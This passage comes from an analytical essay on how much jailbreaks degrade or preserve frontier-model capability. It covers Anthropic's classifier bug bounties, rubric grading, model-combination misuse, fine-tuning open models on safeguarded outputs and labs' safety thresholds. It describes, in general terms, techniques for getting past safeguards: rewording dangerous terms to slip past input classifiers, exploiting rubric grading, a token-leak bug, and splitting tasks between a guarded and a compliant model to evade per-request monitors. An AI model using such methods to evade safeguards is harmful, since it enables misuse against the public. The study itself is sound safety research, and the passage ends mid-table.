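All the recent measurements of the jailbreak tax also come from one model family, Claude. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold elsewhere and call for replications on other models and in other fields, but nobody seems to have published a direct one since May 2026. The security company Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* provides indirect evidence from cybersecurity. It reports that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked on long agentic tasks and appeared to preserve the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks. If that account is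 accurate, the small tax isn't limited to Claude or biology, and the way the researchers adapted the attacks may explain much of the heavy loss in Anthropic's agentic test.

A more direct experiment would give the same difficult tasks to a helpful-only model, in plain words, and to the jailbroken product with its safeguards running, then compare the results. Few people outside the companies could do this. In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training, so that researchers could measure how much jailbreaks reduce performance on harmful tasks with checkable answers, such as some in cybersecurity.

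## How close have real attackers come to the unrestricted model's answers?

Anthropic's tests of its safety classifiers come fairly close to this experiment. Attackers try to make a guarded model answer a fixed list of harmful questions, and graders compare the results with a helpful-only model's answers to the same questions, asked without a jailbreak. Nobody can safely check whether the instructions would work, so the grading is cruder than for questions with an answer key. But an answer counts only if the attacker got it past running safeguards. Most studies of the jailbreak tax measured this ability to get past safeguards separately or not at all.

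### Grading against unrestricted answers

Sharma and colleagues call their method rubric grading. For each question, they collected five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model listed the key information in each answer and grouped it into topics, usually 8 to 18. It then merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping mainly the topics that most of the answers covered and leaving out common knowledge, safety advice and anything already in the question.

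To grade a jailbroken answer, a model first turned it back into plain English if the attacker had disguised it. A grader then gave one point for each rubric topic that the answer covered. Most helpful-only answers cover only about two-thirds of the topics themselves, so the pass mark depends on their average and not on a perfect score. If α is the average number of topics that the helpful-only answers cover, a jailbroken answer passes at half detail when

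$$\text{topics covered} \ge \lceil \alpha / 2 \rceil$$

One published rubric has 12 topics, and the helpful-only answers covered 9.2 of them on average. Half of that is 4.6, which is rounded up, so an answer needed 5 topics to pass. On a more typical rubric, an answer could pass with about a third of the topics. The researchers also reported results at a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the helpful-only answers contained.

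The automated tests, which had no human attackers, used a lower pass mark of a quarter of the helpful-only average, with a minimum of two topics. Unlike the bug bounty, they also had a final check, in which a model judged whether the answer addressed the original question.

### The first bug bounty

Anthropic ran the bounty through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws, and published the results in January 2025. Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind two prototype classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400).

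Participants had ten questions about CBRN weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered at half detail. They got much more help than real attackers would. They had a description of the system's design, and for most of the programme they also learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

The participants sent in 113 reports, and the researchers set aside 28, mostly because they weren't applicable or covered the wrong subject. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail, but none answered all ten. At matching detail, no report answered more than five. Attackers can combine several jailbreaks, so the researchers also pooled each participant's best answers across all their reports. Even then, no participant answered more than six questions at matching detail.

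In one report that initially looked like a complete jailbreak, the participant had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The researchers reasonably didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, but a real attacker could have benefited from the error too.

The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Hardly anyone would pay for a product like that, so the bounty is weak evidence about the safeguards a company could use. The payments also gave participants little reason to improve an answer past half detail, so they might have answered more than five or six questions at matching detail if Anthropic had paid for the extra detail.

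The questions also varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports answered the hardest one at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. The total out of ten therefore depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. An attacker who is missing one essential step may also gain little from the other nine. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious user would need answered.

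### Reworded questions

The researchers then ran a random 10% of the bounty prompts on several versions of the system to see how much each safeguard contributed. The table shows the share of prompts that got an answer with at least half the detail.

| Version | Prompts that passed |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | About 16% |
| Safety-trained model, no classifiers | About 14% |
| Safety-trained model, input classifier | 2% |
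| Safety-trained model, both classifiers | 0.5% |

About 84% of the attack prompts got less than half the usual detail from the helpful-only model. This looks odd, because this kind of model has no refusal training and its own answers were the standard for passing. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions. In most reports, participants replaced dangerous terms with milder or vaguer ones to get past the input classifier, and the model then answered the milder question. A random sample presumably also contains failed experiments and fragments of longer conversations, so rewording may not explain all of the 84%.

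This loss is separate from the jailbreak tax, which is measured by comparing answers to the same question. The model may answer a reworded question perfectly, but the attacker has asked for less than they need. The two losses can combine. Suppose a perfect answer to the reworded question would contain 60% of what the attacker wants, and the jailbreak also reduces the answer's quality by 10%. The attacker ends up with about 54%, but a benchmark that keeps its questions fixed would detect only the 10% loss.

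A more capable model won't necessarily recover what the rewording removed. It could guess what the attacker wants, but a safety-trained model might then refuse. An expert may be able to apply a general answer to the specific problem, so rewording probably hinders experts less than novices.

In Anthropic's automated tests, 86% of attacks succeeded against a safety-trained model without classifiers, compared with 14% in the table. The difference comes partly from how the researchers chose the attacks, though the subject and the pass mark also differed. For the automated tests, they discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, which would have removed most of the prompts that no longer conveyed the original question. A jailbreak success rate therefore means little without the helpful-only model's rate on the same prompts.

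### High scores for poor answers

Even the answers that passed were often less useful than their scores suggest. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly used harmless-looking rewording and requests for very long answers. An answer gets a point for mentioning a topic anywhere, so a long technical answer can collect points from details that have little to do with the task.

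On the rubric with 12 topics, one submission scored 8, or 87% of the helpful-only average of 9.2, without mentioning the dangerous substance in question. The researchers judged this answer less useful for the harmful task than a helpful-only answer because it lacked the context someone would need to carry the task out. They concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. The researchers built the classifiers and so had an interest in this conclusion, but the examples they published support it.

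Rubrics can also give a good answer too low a score. A correct answer that uses a different method from the five helpful-only answers would miss many of the topics. An answer that is better than all five gets no extra credit, so this grading can't show whether an attacker got more from the product than the helpful-only model would give. If most of the five answers share a mistake, it can become a topic that earns a point.

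Uplift also depends on which details an attacker gets, not just how many. If half of the unrestricted answer is in any textbook, an attacker could pass by getting only that half and gain nothing over the counterfactual baseline. An attacker who gets only the other half gains almost all of the uplift, because they can look up the rest.

### Later attacks

Attackers did better in the next test. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, again using Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

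Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal, its term for a complete jailbreak, and another to be borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question. The other two participants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Whether a jailbreak is universal matters less to an attacker who needs only eight answers than to one with a long project.

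The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a real product it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses they found. The grader, a Claude model, also made some mistakes and refused to grade about 1% of the submissions. Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes, which is too few to matter much.

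In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a successor paper from January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues retested the older design and tried three new ones. The older design checks questions and answers separately, so it can miss an answer disguised to make sense only alongside the question. The new designs use an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. The two-stage version saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to its stronger classifier. The production version first screens exchanges with a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

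Participants again had eight questions. The researchers called an attack high-risk if it answered more than five of them at half detail.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | High-risk attacks per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty |
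| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

Participants reported that the four attacks in the first row took an average of 27 hours each to find. This makes the first bounty's result look much less reassuring, since nobody there found such an attack in thousands of hours. But the retested version refused less than 0.1% of production traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, so part of the difference in results probably comes from making the classifiers usable.

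Two attacks of the kind that got past the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Rubric grading may miss this loss of accuracy, because an answer can mention the right topics and still get the details wrong.

Participants spent about 1,700 hours on the production version, which refused only 0.05% of traffic. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find. For this test and the one on the two-stage version, Anthropic had raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and added a small bonus for answers with 75% of the detail in the unrestricted model's answers, so participants had more reason to go beyond half. According to the paper's abstract, no attack got answers to all eight questions "comparable in detail" to an undefended model's. "Comparable" here still meant half the detail, which the first paper had distinguished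 from matching detail.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers. That jailbreak seems to be from the public challenge, because the original bounty produced none. The summary doesn't mention the four attacks from the retest.

Anthropic has published less about how close attackers have come to unrestricted answers from its newer models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is a good result against a known attack, but a block rate doesn't measure how much useful detail the remaining attempts get or predict how well the classifier would handle a modified version of the technique.

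When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic compared the evidence with public sources. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that the company decided some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Comparing outputs with public sources is more relevant to estimating uplift than a rubric score, though here the comparison rests on Anthropic's own judgment. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity, which might make such disputes easier to settle.

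### What an unsuccessful search shows

If attackers search for a complete jailbreak and find none, this puts a limit on how easy one is to find. Suppose that attackers find complete jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rT}$$

If attackers find complete jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So when a search finds none, we can rule out rates above 3/*T* with 95% confidence. For the 1,736 hours spent on the production version, the upper limit on the rate is one complete jailbreak per 580 hours. For the first bounty, it is one per 1,600 hours, or one per 1,100 using the lower estimate of the hours.

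These limits are weak given how much effort people put into attacking a popular product. If the true rate were one complete jailbreak per 2,000 hours, a test as long as the one on the production version would find none about 42% of the time. But if people then spent 10,000 hours attacking the released product, they would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

The comparison between designs is uncertain for the same reason. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with a 12% chance of no more than one. The production version is therefore probably better, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The absence of complete jailbreaks is even weaker evidence, because the older design would have produced only about 1.1 on average in the same number of queries, and none about a third of the time.

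A constant rate is also too simple, because attackers learn as they go and some are much better than others. In the public challenge, all four successes came in the last two days, so a five-day test would have missed them. Bounty participants found no complete jailbreak of the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The low-tax attack that Zhu and colleagues tested also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

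The hours are more useful as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find. If it takes a skilled person 30 or 100 hours, some attackers will give up, and the developer has more time to notice the blocked attempts and respond. But if the first attacker's jailbreak becomes public, others can use it without repeating the work. The hours can help a developer estimate how soon someone will find a complete jailbreak, but they are no reason to lower the estimate of the harm it would allow.

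## Can attackers do more than the helpful-only test shows?

Developers usually estimate the harm from a complete jailbreak by testing one version of a model, with one set of tools, for a limited time. Attackers don't have to work within those limits. They may get better results from the model than the testers did, have better software by the time they start, or combine the model with other models, specialist programs or their own expertise. Any of these can make the published score understate the most that attackers could do, even when the helpful-only model matches the product in everything except its refusals.

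Combination is the hardest to account for because it raises what an attacker can achieve both with a jailbroken model and without one.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got out of a model and the most that anyone could get out of it. Testing can prove that a model can do a task but not that it can't, because other people might succeed where the testers failed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on capability.

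What a model can do depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools, feeds back the results and controls when it tries again. Riegler and colleagues cite a 2026 study called AgentFlow, which compared publicly ranked harnesses on 89 command-line tasks. With the same model, success rates ranged from about 20% to about 80%. This range probably overstates how far a developer's own tests would fall short, since it includes harnesses that no careful tester would choose. But if the testers' harness gets 60% and the best one gets 80%, the true figure is a third higher than the test score, which is still enough to move a model past a safety threshold.

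An attacker who can spend more on computing than the testers did should also expect better results. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks with a budget of 100 million tokens. Within that budget, the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still rising when it reached the limit, and AISI expected further gains from a larger budget.

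Evaluators can use the unguarded model, consult its developers, and sometimes train it further on the task. A test gives a credible upper limit on what attackers could do only if these advantages outweigh their greater numbers and extra time. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can resist training, notes that prompting alone may miss a model's worst-case capabilities, especially when attackers can retrain the model themselves.

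How much elicitation a developer needs to do depends on which attacker it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise that its elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in each threat it considers. The review gives this part of the framework 75%, because the company doesn't explain what resources it assumes attackers have or how much computing it would use for fine-tuning. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the tests match the resources of a lone novice or a government laboratory. A well-funded group with months to work on one model could easily outdo professional testers.

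### Better tools after the test

A helpful-only test score can also go out of date. A model's weights may stay the same while it is on sale, but the software around it, called a harness, keeps improving. AgentFlow, which uses a program to search for better harnesses, gives an idea of how much a fixed model can gain. Riegler and colleagues report that a week of searching with an open-weight model, on a cluster of 192 processors, found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. Few criminals could afford that much computing, but a government could.

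Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and the developer's limit is 50%. If better harnesses raise the score by a quarter during the product's life, the model reaches the limit without any change to its weights. A company that hosts its own model can repeat the test when better tools appear and tighten its safeguards if necessary. But a company can't recall weights it has published, so Riegler and colleagues want it to do its elicitation testing before release.

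### Combination and the ordering argument

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), an early paper on the problem with combinations, argues that testing models one at a time is inadequate because an attacker can misuse two models together even if each is safe alone. A strong model may refuse all harmful requests, while a weak model may comply with them but be unable to do the difficult parts. In the paper's experiments, combinations produced insecure code, manipulative tweets and other harmful material at much higher rates than either model did alone. The paper concludes that even a perfectly aligned frontier model can contribute to misuse without producing a malicious output.

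This doesn't overturn the ordering argument, which still works when the attacker has other tools. Let *T* stand for everything else the attacker has, including other models, software and expert knowledge. With the same tools on both sides,

$$H(\text{jailbroken} + T) \le H(\text{helpful-only} + T)$$

But a developer that tests the helpful-only model without *T* has estimated only H(helpful-only). The argument doesn't show that this figure is higher than H(jailbroken + *T*), the harm the developer wants to bound.

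Suppose the invented attacker's figures in the first section came from the product alone, and that good software and an open-weight model would change them as follows:

| Access to the product | Product alone | With other tools and models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 28 |
| Safeguarded | 12 | 40 |
| Jailbroken | 30 | 55 |
| Helpful-only | 50 | 65 |

The order is the same in both columns. But a developer who published 50 as the most harm possible under a jailbreak would be wrong, since the real attacker reaches 55. The developer would also overstate the uplift by testing the product alone, where unrestricted access appears to add 40 (50 minus 10). When the other tools are available, the jailbroken product adds only 27 over having no access and 15 over the safeguarded product.

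Riegler and colleagues provide a small real example in which both things happened. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and built a pipeline around a very small language model to find them. The full pipeline found all nine. Without the pipeline's handcrafted parts, the same model triggered none of the flaws and pointed to only two of the right lines. A test of the model alone would therefore have missed almost everything the system could do. But conventional software accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the one find credited to the model's own analysis duplicated another component's. The ceiling went from almost nothing to nine, and the baseline without a language model rose nearly as far. (The researchers had tuned the pipeline on these nine flaws, so its perfect score is no guide to how it would do elsewhere.)

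### What a guarded model adds to a weak one

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turned this into something researchers can measure. They imagine an attacker who has a weak model that complies with any request and a strong model that refuses harmful ones. Misuse uplift is what the strong model adds:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{attack}} - r_{\text{weak}}$$

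Here *r* is the share of harmful tasks completed correctly. The first rate is what the attacker gets by using the strong model, whether through a jailbreak or in combination with the weak one. The second is what the attacker gets by asking the weak model alone.

Older benchmarks were of little use for this. On one widely used set of questions, two of Anthropic's guarded models answered more than 99.9%, so the set couldn't test safeguards. On another, weak models already did so well that a strong model could score only slightly higher. Brown and colleagues wanted questions that a guarded model refuses, a weak model gets wrong and a strong unguarded model gets right. They generated 4,800 candidates. Three strong, compliant models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and guarded Claude models refused 1,227 of those. Removing the questions that weak models could answer left 50 in biology and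 some in cybersecurity.

The table gives the share of the 50 questions answered correctly. The last column shows the stronger of the two combinations the researchers tried.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Combined with a weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
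| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The weak model alone did about as well as random guessing, which would be 25% if each question had four options. On that assumption, the uplift from the combination ranges from about 21 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 refused nearly everything when asked directly, and even the best jailbreak left the attacker scoring below random guessing, yet the combination answered half the questions correctly. The combination improved most on ordinary jailbreaks for GPT-5, which had the best defences against them, and offered little or no improvement for models that were easy to jailbreak.

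The same study has some direct evidence for the ordering. On questions the strong model was willing to answer, involving the weak model gave lower accuracy than asking the strong model alone. Involving a weaker model is worthwhile only when the strong model refuses, so an attacker with the helpful-only version would have no reason to do it, except for parts of the work where another tool does better.

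Fifty questions are a small sample. Treating them as a random draw from a larger set gives a 95% margin of about 14 points either way on GPT-5's score, much wider than the roughly 2 points the researchers report. The answer key could also be wrong, because it relies on agreement between three models, which could all make the same mistake.

### How much of the gap a combination closes

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, measured something closer to the comparison a developer needs. They asked how near an open-weight model could come to an unrestricted frontier model if it had help only from answers that the frontier model's safeguards allow. Their measure is

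$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{helped}} - m_{\text{open}}}{m_{\text{unrestricted}} - m_{\text{open}}}$$

where *m* is the graded quality of answers to eight chemical-weapons tasks that Sharma and colleagues had used. A result of 0% means the help was worthless, and 100% means the open model had caught up.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frontier model, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap. The smallest open model tested recovered 24.7%. Giving the open model public chemistry textbooks instead of the frontier model's answers produced no gain, so the improvement didn't come merely from more chemistry text.

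The result depends on the grading method. Under the rubric method from Anthropic's classifier tests, the figure for the same Llama model was 61.5%. Kaunismaa and colleagues give good reasons to prefer the lower number. When they planted errors in good answers, the rubric score fell for only 10.5% of the errors, while their grading method detected about half. Their method also matched human experts' choice of the better of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the rubrics.

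The researchers had no access to a helpful-only model, so the "unrestricted" model in this study was a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the jailbreak made its answers worse, the study would understate the gap and overstate the share recovered. To check, they compared Claude with and without the jailbreak on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. It averaged 2.85 with the jailbreak and 2.75 without, on a scale from 0 to 8, so the jailbreak didn't lower its scores.

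Like the best attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, this jailbreak had little or no tax. The researchers think it may even have improved the answers slightly. The difference could also be chance, since each average has an uncertainty of 0.04 and the gap of 0.10 isn't much larger than the two combined. If the improvement is real, it is a small example of the elicitation gap, because a tester who never tried the jailbreak's wording on the helpful-only version would have missed it. However, the check used harmless tasks, so it can't rule out that the jailbroken model gave weaker answers than it could have on the harmful ones.

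Help from newer frontier models made the same open model more capable. With help from Claude Opus 4, Llama 3.3 70B closed 71.1% of the original gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other companies' releases can therefore increase the most a model can do, even if its own developer has changed nothing. The 71.1% is not the share of Opus 4's own ability that leaked past its safeguards, because Opus 4 is stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model's gap to it would be larger.

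### What the attacker already has

These findings also mean that a complete jailbreak can add less. In one experiment, Kaunismaa and colleagues gave an open model help from a frontier model. The open model recovered 33.7% of the gap with the frontier model's harmless answers and 50.9% with its unrestricted ones. Safeguards therefore cut the gain by about a third, and an attacker who removed them would have gained about 17 more points, not the full 51.

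A similar calculation applies to GPT-5. The benchmark kept only questions that strong unguarded models seemed able to answer, so suppose a complete jailbreak would bring GPT-5's score close to 100%. The jailbreak would then add about 49 points, because the combination already gets 50.6%. Comparing it with the weak model alone, which gets 25%, would overstate the gain as 75 points.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release a product should compare the world with the product to the world without it. The help that attackers get from the product's harmless answers then belongs in its uplift, not in the baseline. A developer deciding how much to spend on stopping jailbreaks should compare the jailbroken product with the safeguarded one, because a classifier that blocks harmful answers doesn't reduce what attackers gain from harmless ones.

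Those gains depend on the monitoring in place. Brown and colleagues found that a filter checking one request at a time could barely distinguish requests made for the combination from ordinary ones, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor that checked a user's whole history scored 0.86. Better monitoring of this kind reduces what an attacker can get without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak that also evades the monitoring becomes more useful to an attacker.

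Attackers can also use other models. The benchmark's 50 questions were hard for the small open-weight model that served as the baseline. But two of the three models that supplied the answer key, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, also have open weights, and they complied with the requests and by construction got every question right. An attacker who could run either of them would have gained nothing on this test from GPT-5, with or without its safeguards. The small model may still be a sensible baseline for someone limited to an ordinary computer, but the measured uplift could fall from dozens of points to zero if the baseline were one of these equally available models.

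In June 2026, the US government used export controls to suspend foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic replied that the software flaws in question were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious interest in arguing that the jailbreak added little to what existing tools could do, but its claim was hard to check because there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added.

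The draft severity scale that Anthropic published afterwards first scores a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and the scoring stops there if it adds nothing. In one hypothetical example, a model finds a famous software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find that flaw, but the same output scores zero today because every scanner detects it. The scale also allows a higher rating when a jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other known weaknesses. Riegler and colleagues add that the public tool must reach its result in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. This condition is fair because it puts the same tools on both sides of the comparison.

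Including rival products in the baseline can understate how much companies' models together help attackers. Riegler and colleagues cite AISI's results for two closed models announced or tested in April 2026, which scored 68.6% and 71.4% on expert-level cybersecurity tasks. If each company counts the other's model as something attackers already have, each can report almost no uplift, though attackers would be far worse off if neither model existed. Rivals' products also have safeguards, so they belong in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get around them.

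### The lag of open-weight models

Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so the best of these is in effect a helpful-only model that anyone can use. The capability that attackers gain from a complete jailbreak of a closed product is therefore roughly the difference between that product and the best open-weight model.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
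|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from a single model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short cybersecurity tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated operations, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The longer lag probably matters more for serious attacks, which take many steps. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so its measurements suggest the lag has narrowed, while Epoch's average lag for general capability has grown slightly. Both changes are small, so neither trend is certain.

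A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. The four-month lag Epoch reports corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, two closed models produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has observed. At a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would reach that level between August and November.

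So the added harm from a jailbreak is greatest soon after release and shrinks as open models catch up. The total harm an attacker can do may keep growing, because better open models increase what attackers can do without the jailbreak and don't reduce what they can do with it. A developer that reports only the falling uplift would be right about its own product, but attackers would be no less dangerous. None of these four estimates measures help with biological weapons, where the gap could be different. A lag measured on public benchmarks may also be too short if developers have tuned their open models to those benchmarks.

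The last table shows each factor's effect relative to a test that compares the helpful-only model alone with an attacker who has only the internet. "Baseline" here means everything the attacker has without the jailbreak, including the safeguarded product.

| Factor | Ceiling with a jailbreak | Baseline without it | Error in the tested figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers elicit less than an attacker would | Higher than the score | No change | Harm and uplift too low |
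| Harnesses improve after the test | Rises | Rises too, through open models | Harm too low, uplift uncertain |
| Attacker pays for more computing | Rises | Rises if open models also benefit | Harm too low, uplift uncertain |
| Attacker has specialist software or expertise | Rises | Rises, sometimes nearly as much | Harm too low, uplift uncertain |
| Safeguarded product gives useful harmless answers | Little change | Rises | Jailbreak's contribution too high |
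| Stronger open-weight models appear | Rises if the attacker combines them with the product | Rises | Uplift increasingly too high |
| Monitoring of ordinary use improves | No change if the jailbreak evades it | Falls | Overstatement of the jailbreak's contribution shrinks |

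## How does the estimate set the strength that safeguards need?

A developer can compare its estimate of the harm from a complete jailbreak with a limit. If even the unrestricted model can't do enough damage to exceed the limit, the safeguards don't have to resist jailbreaks for that risk. If it can, the argument for releasing the product depends on the safeguards, and the developer needs a target for how robust they must be. To calculate that target from the estimate, the developer also has to know how many people will attack, how long they will persist and how often they will succeed.

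### Threshold rules at three companies

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, has the plainest form of the rule. Anthropic could release a model whose capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds. It could release a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the stricter ASL-3 protections in place and confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't have adequate protections ready in time.

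Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones in the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| Threshold | What the model can do | Jailbreak resistance recommended for the industry |
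|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | A strong case that jailbreaks can't get round the safeguards reliably and for long |
| Novel weapons | Stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team doesn't have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists | Even well-funded, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |

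Safeguards therefore need to be stronger for more capable attackers as well as for more capable models. For the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests measuring a model's uplift against a world in which the best available AI dates from 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, newer products from rivals can't reduce the measured uplift.

Anthropic's own plan for known weapons is more concrete. It will keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, alongside bug bounties, monitoring for new jailbreaks and other measures. But this standard is fixed, so if the next model could do twice as much harm, the same classifiers would leave twice as much risk. Anthropic says it also expects, but won't guarantee, that it will keep meeting its recommendation for the industry, which does depend on the risk.

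OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described work on stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. A developer with a model at the Critical level needs more than resistance to jailbreaks by customers, because the model could do damage before it has any customers.

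*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind applies the rule. The company chooses test scores at which misuse becomes possible and forecasts when its models will reach them. It tests each model without mitigations and introduces them only if the model has the capability. It then argues either that the model can't do the harm (an "inability" safety case) or that the model can, but test attacks show the safeguards are strong enough (a "red teamed" safety case). Because real attackers would put in more effort than the company's testers, the testers get advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

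Sometimes the tests don't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections before deciding whether the model required them, and OpenAI strengthened its controls while Astra's level was still uncertain. This seems the right way to handle doubt, because adding unnecessary safeguards is a smaller mistake than omitting necessary ones. This approach doesn't help when nobody knows a test is wrong, as when a helpful-only model scores well below what the product could do.

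None of this specifies how strong a developer's safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Anthropic's "strong case" leaves nearly as much room for judgment. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own method. Red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but researchers don't yet know how to convert that difficulty into a level of risk.

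### Turning red-team time into risk

Clymer and colleagues try to close this gap with what they call an uplift model. It treats safeguards as a cost in time. Attackers give up eventually, so if safeguards make a project take longer, fewer people finish it. The model needs seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Number of attempts per year | Expert judgment |
| *D* | Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgment |
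| *f(t)* | How long attackers keep going before they stop | Expert judgment |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>*(t)* | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Expert judgment |
| *p*<sub>pre</sub>*(t)* | Chance of success after time *t* with the unrestricted assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
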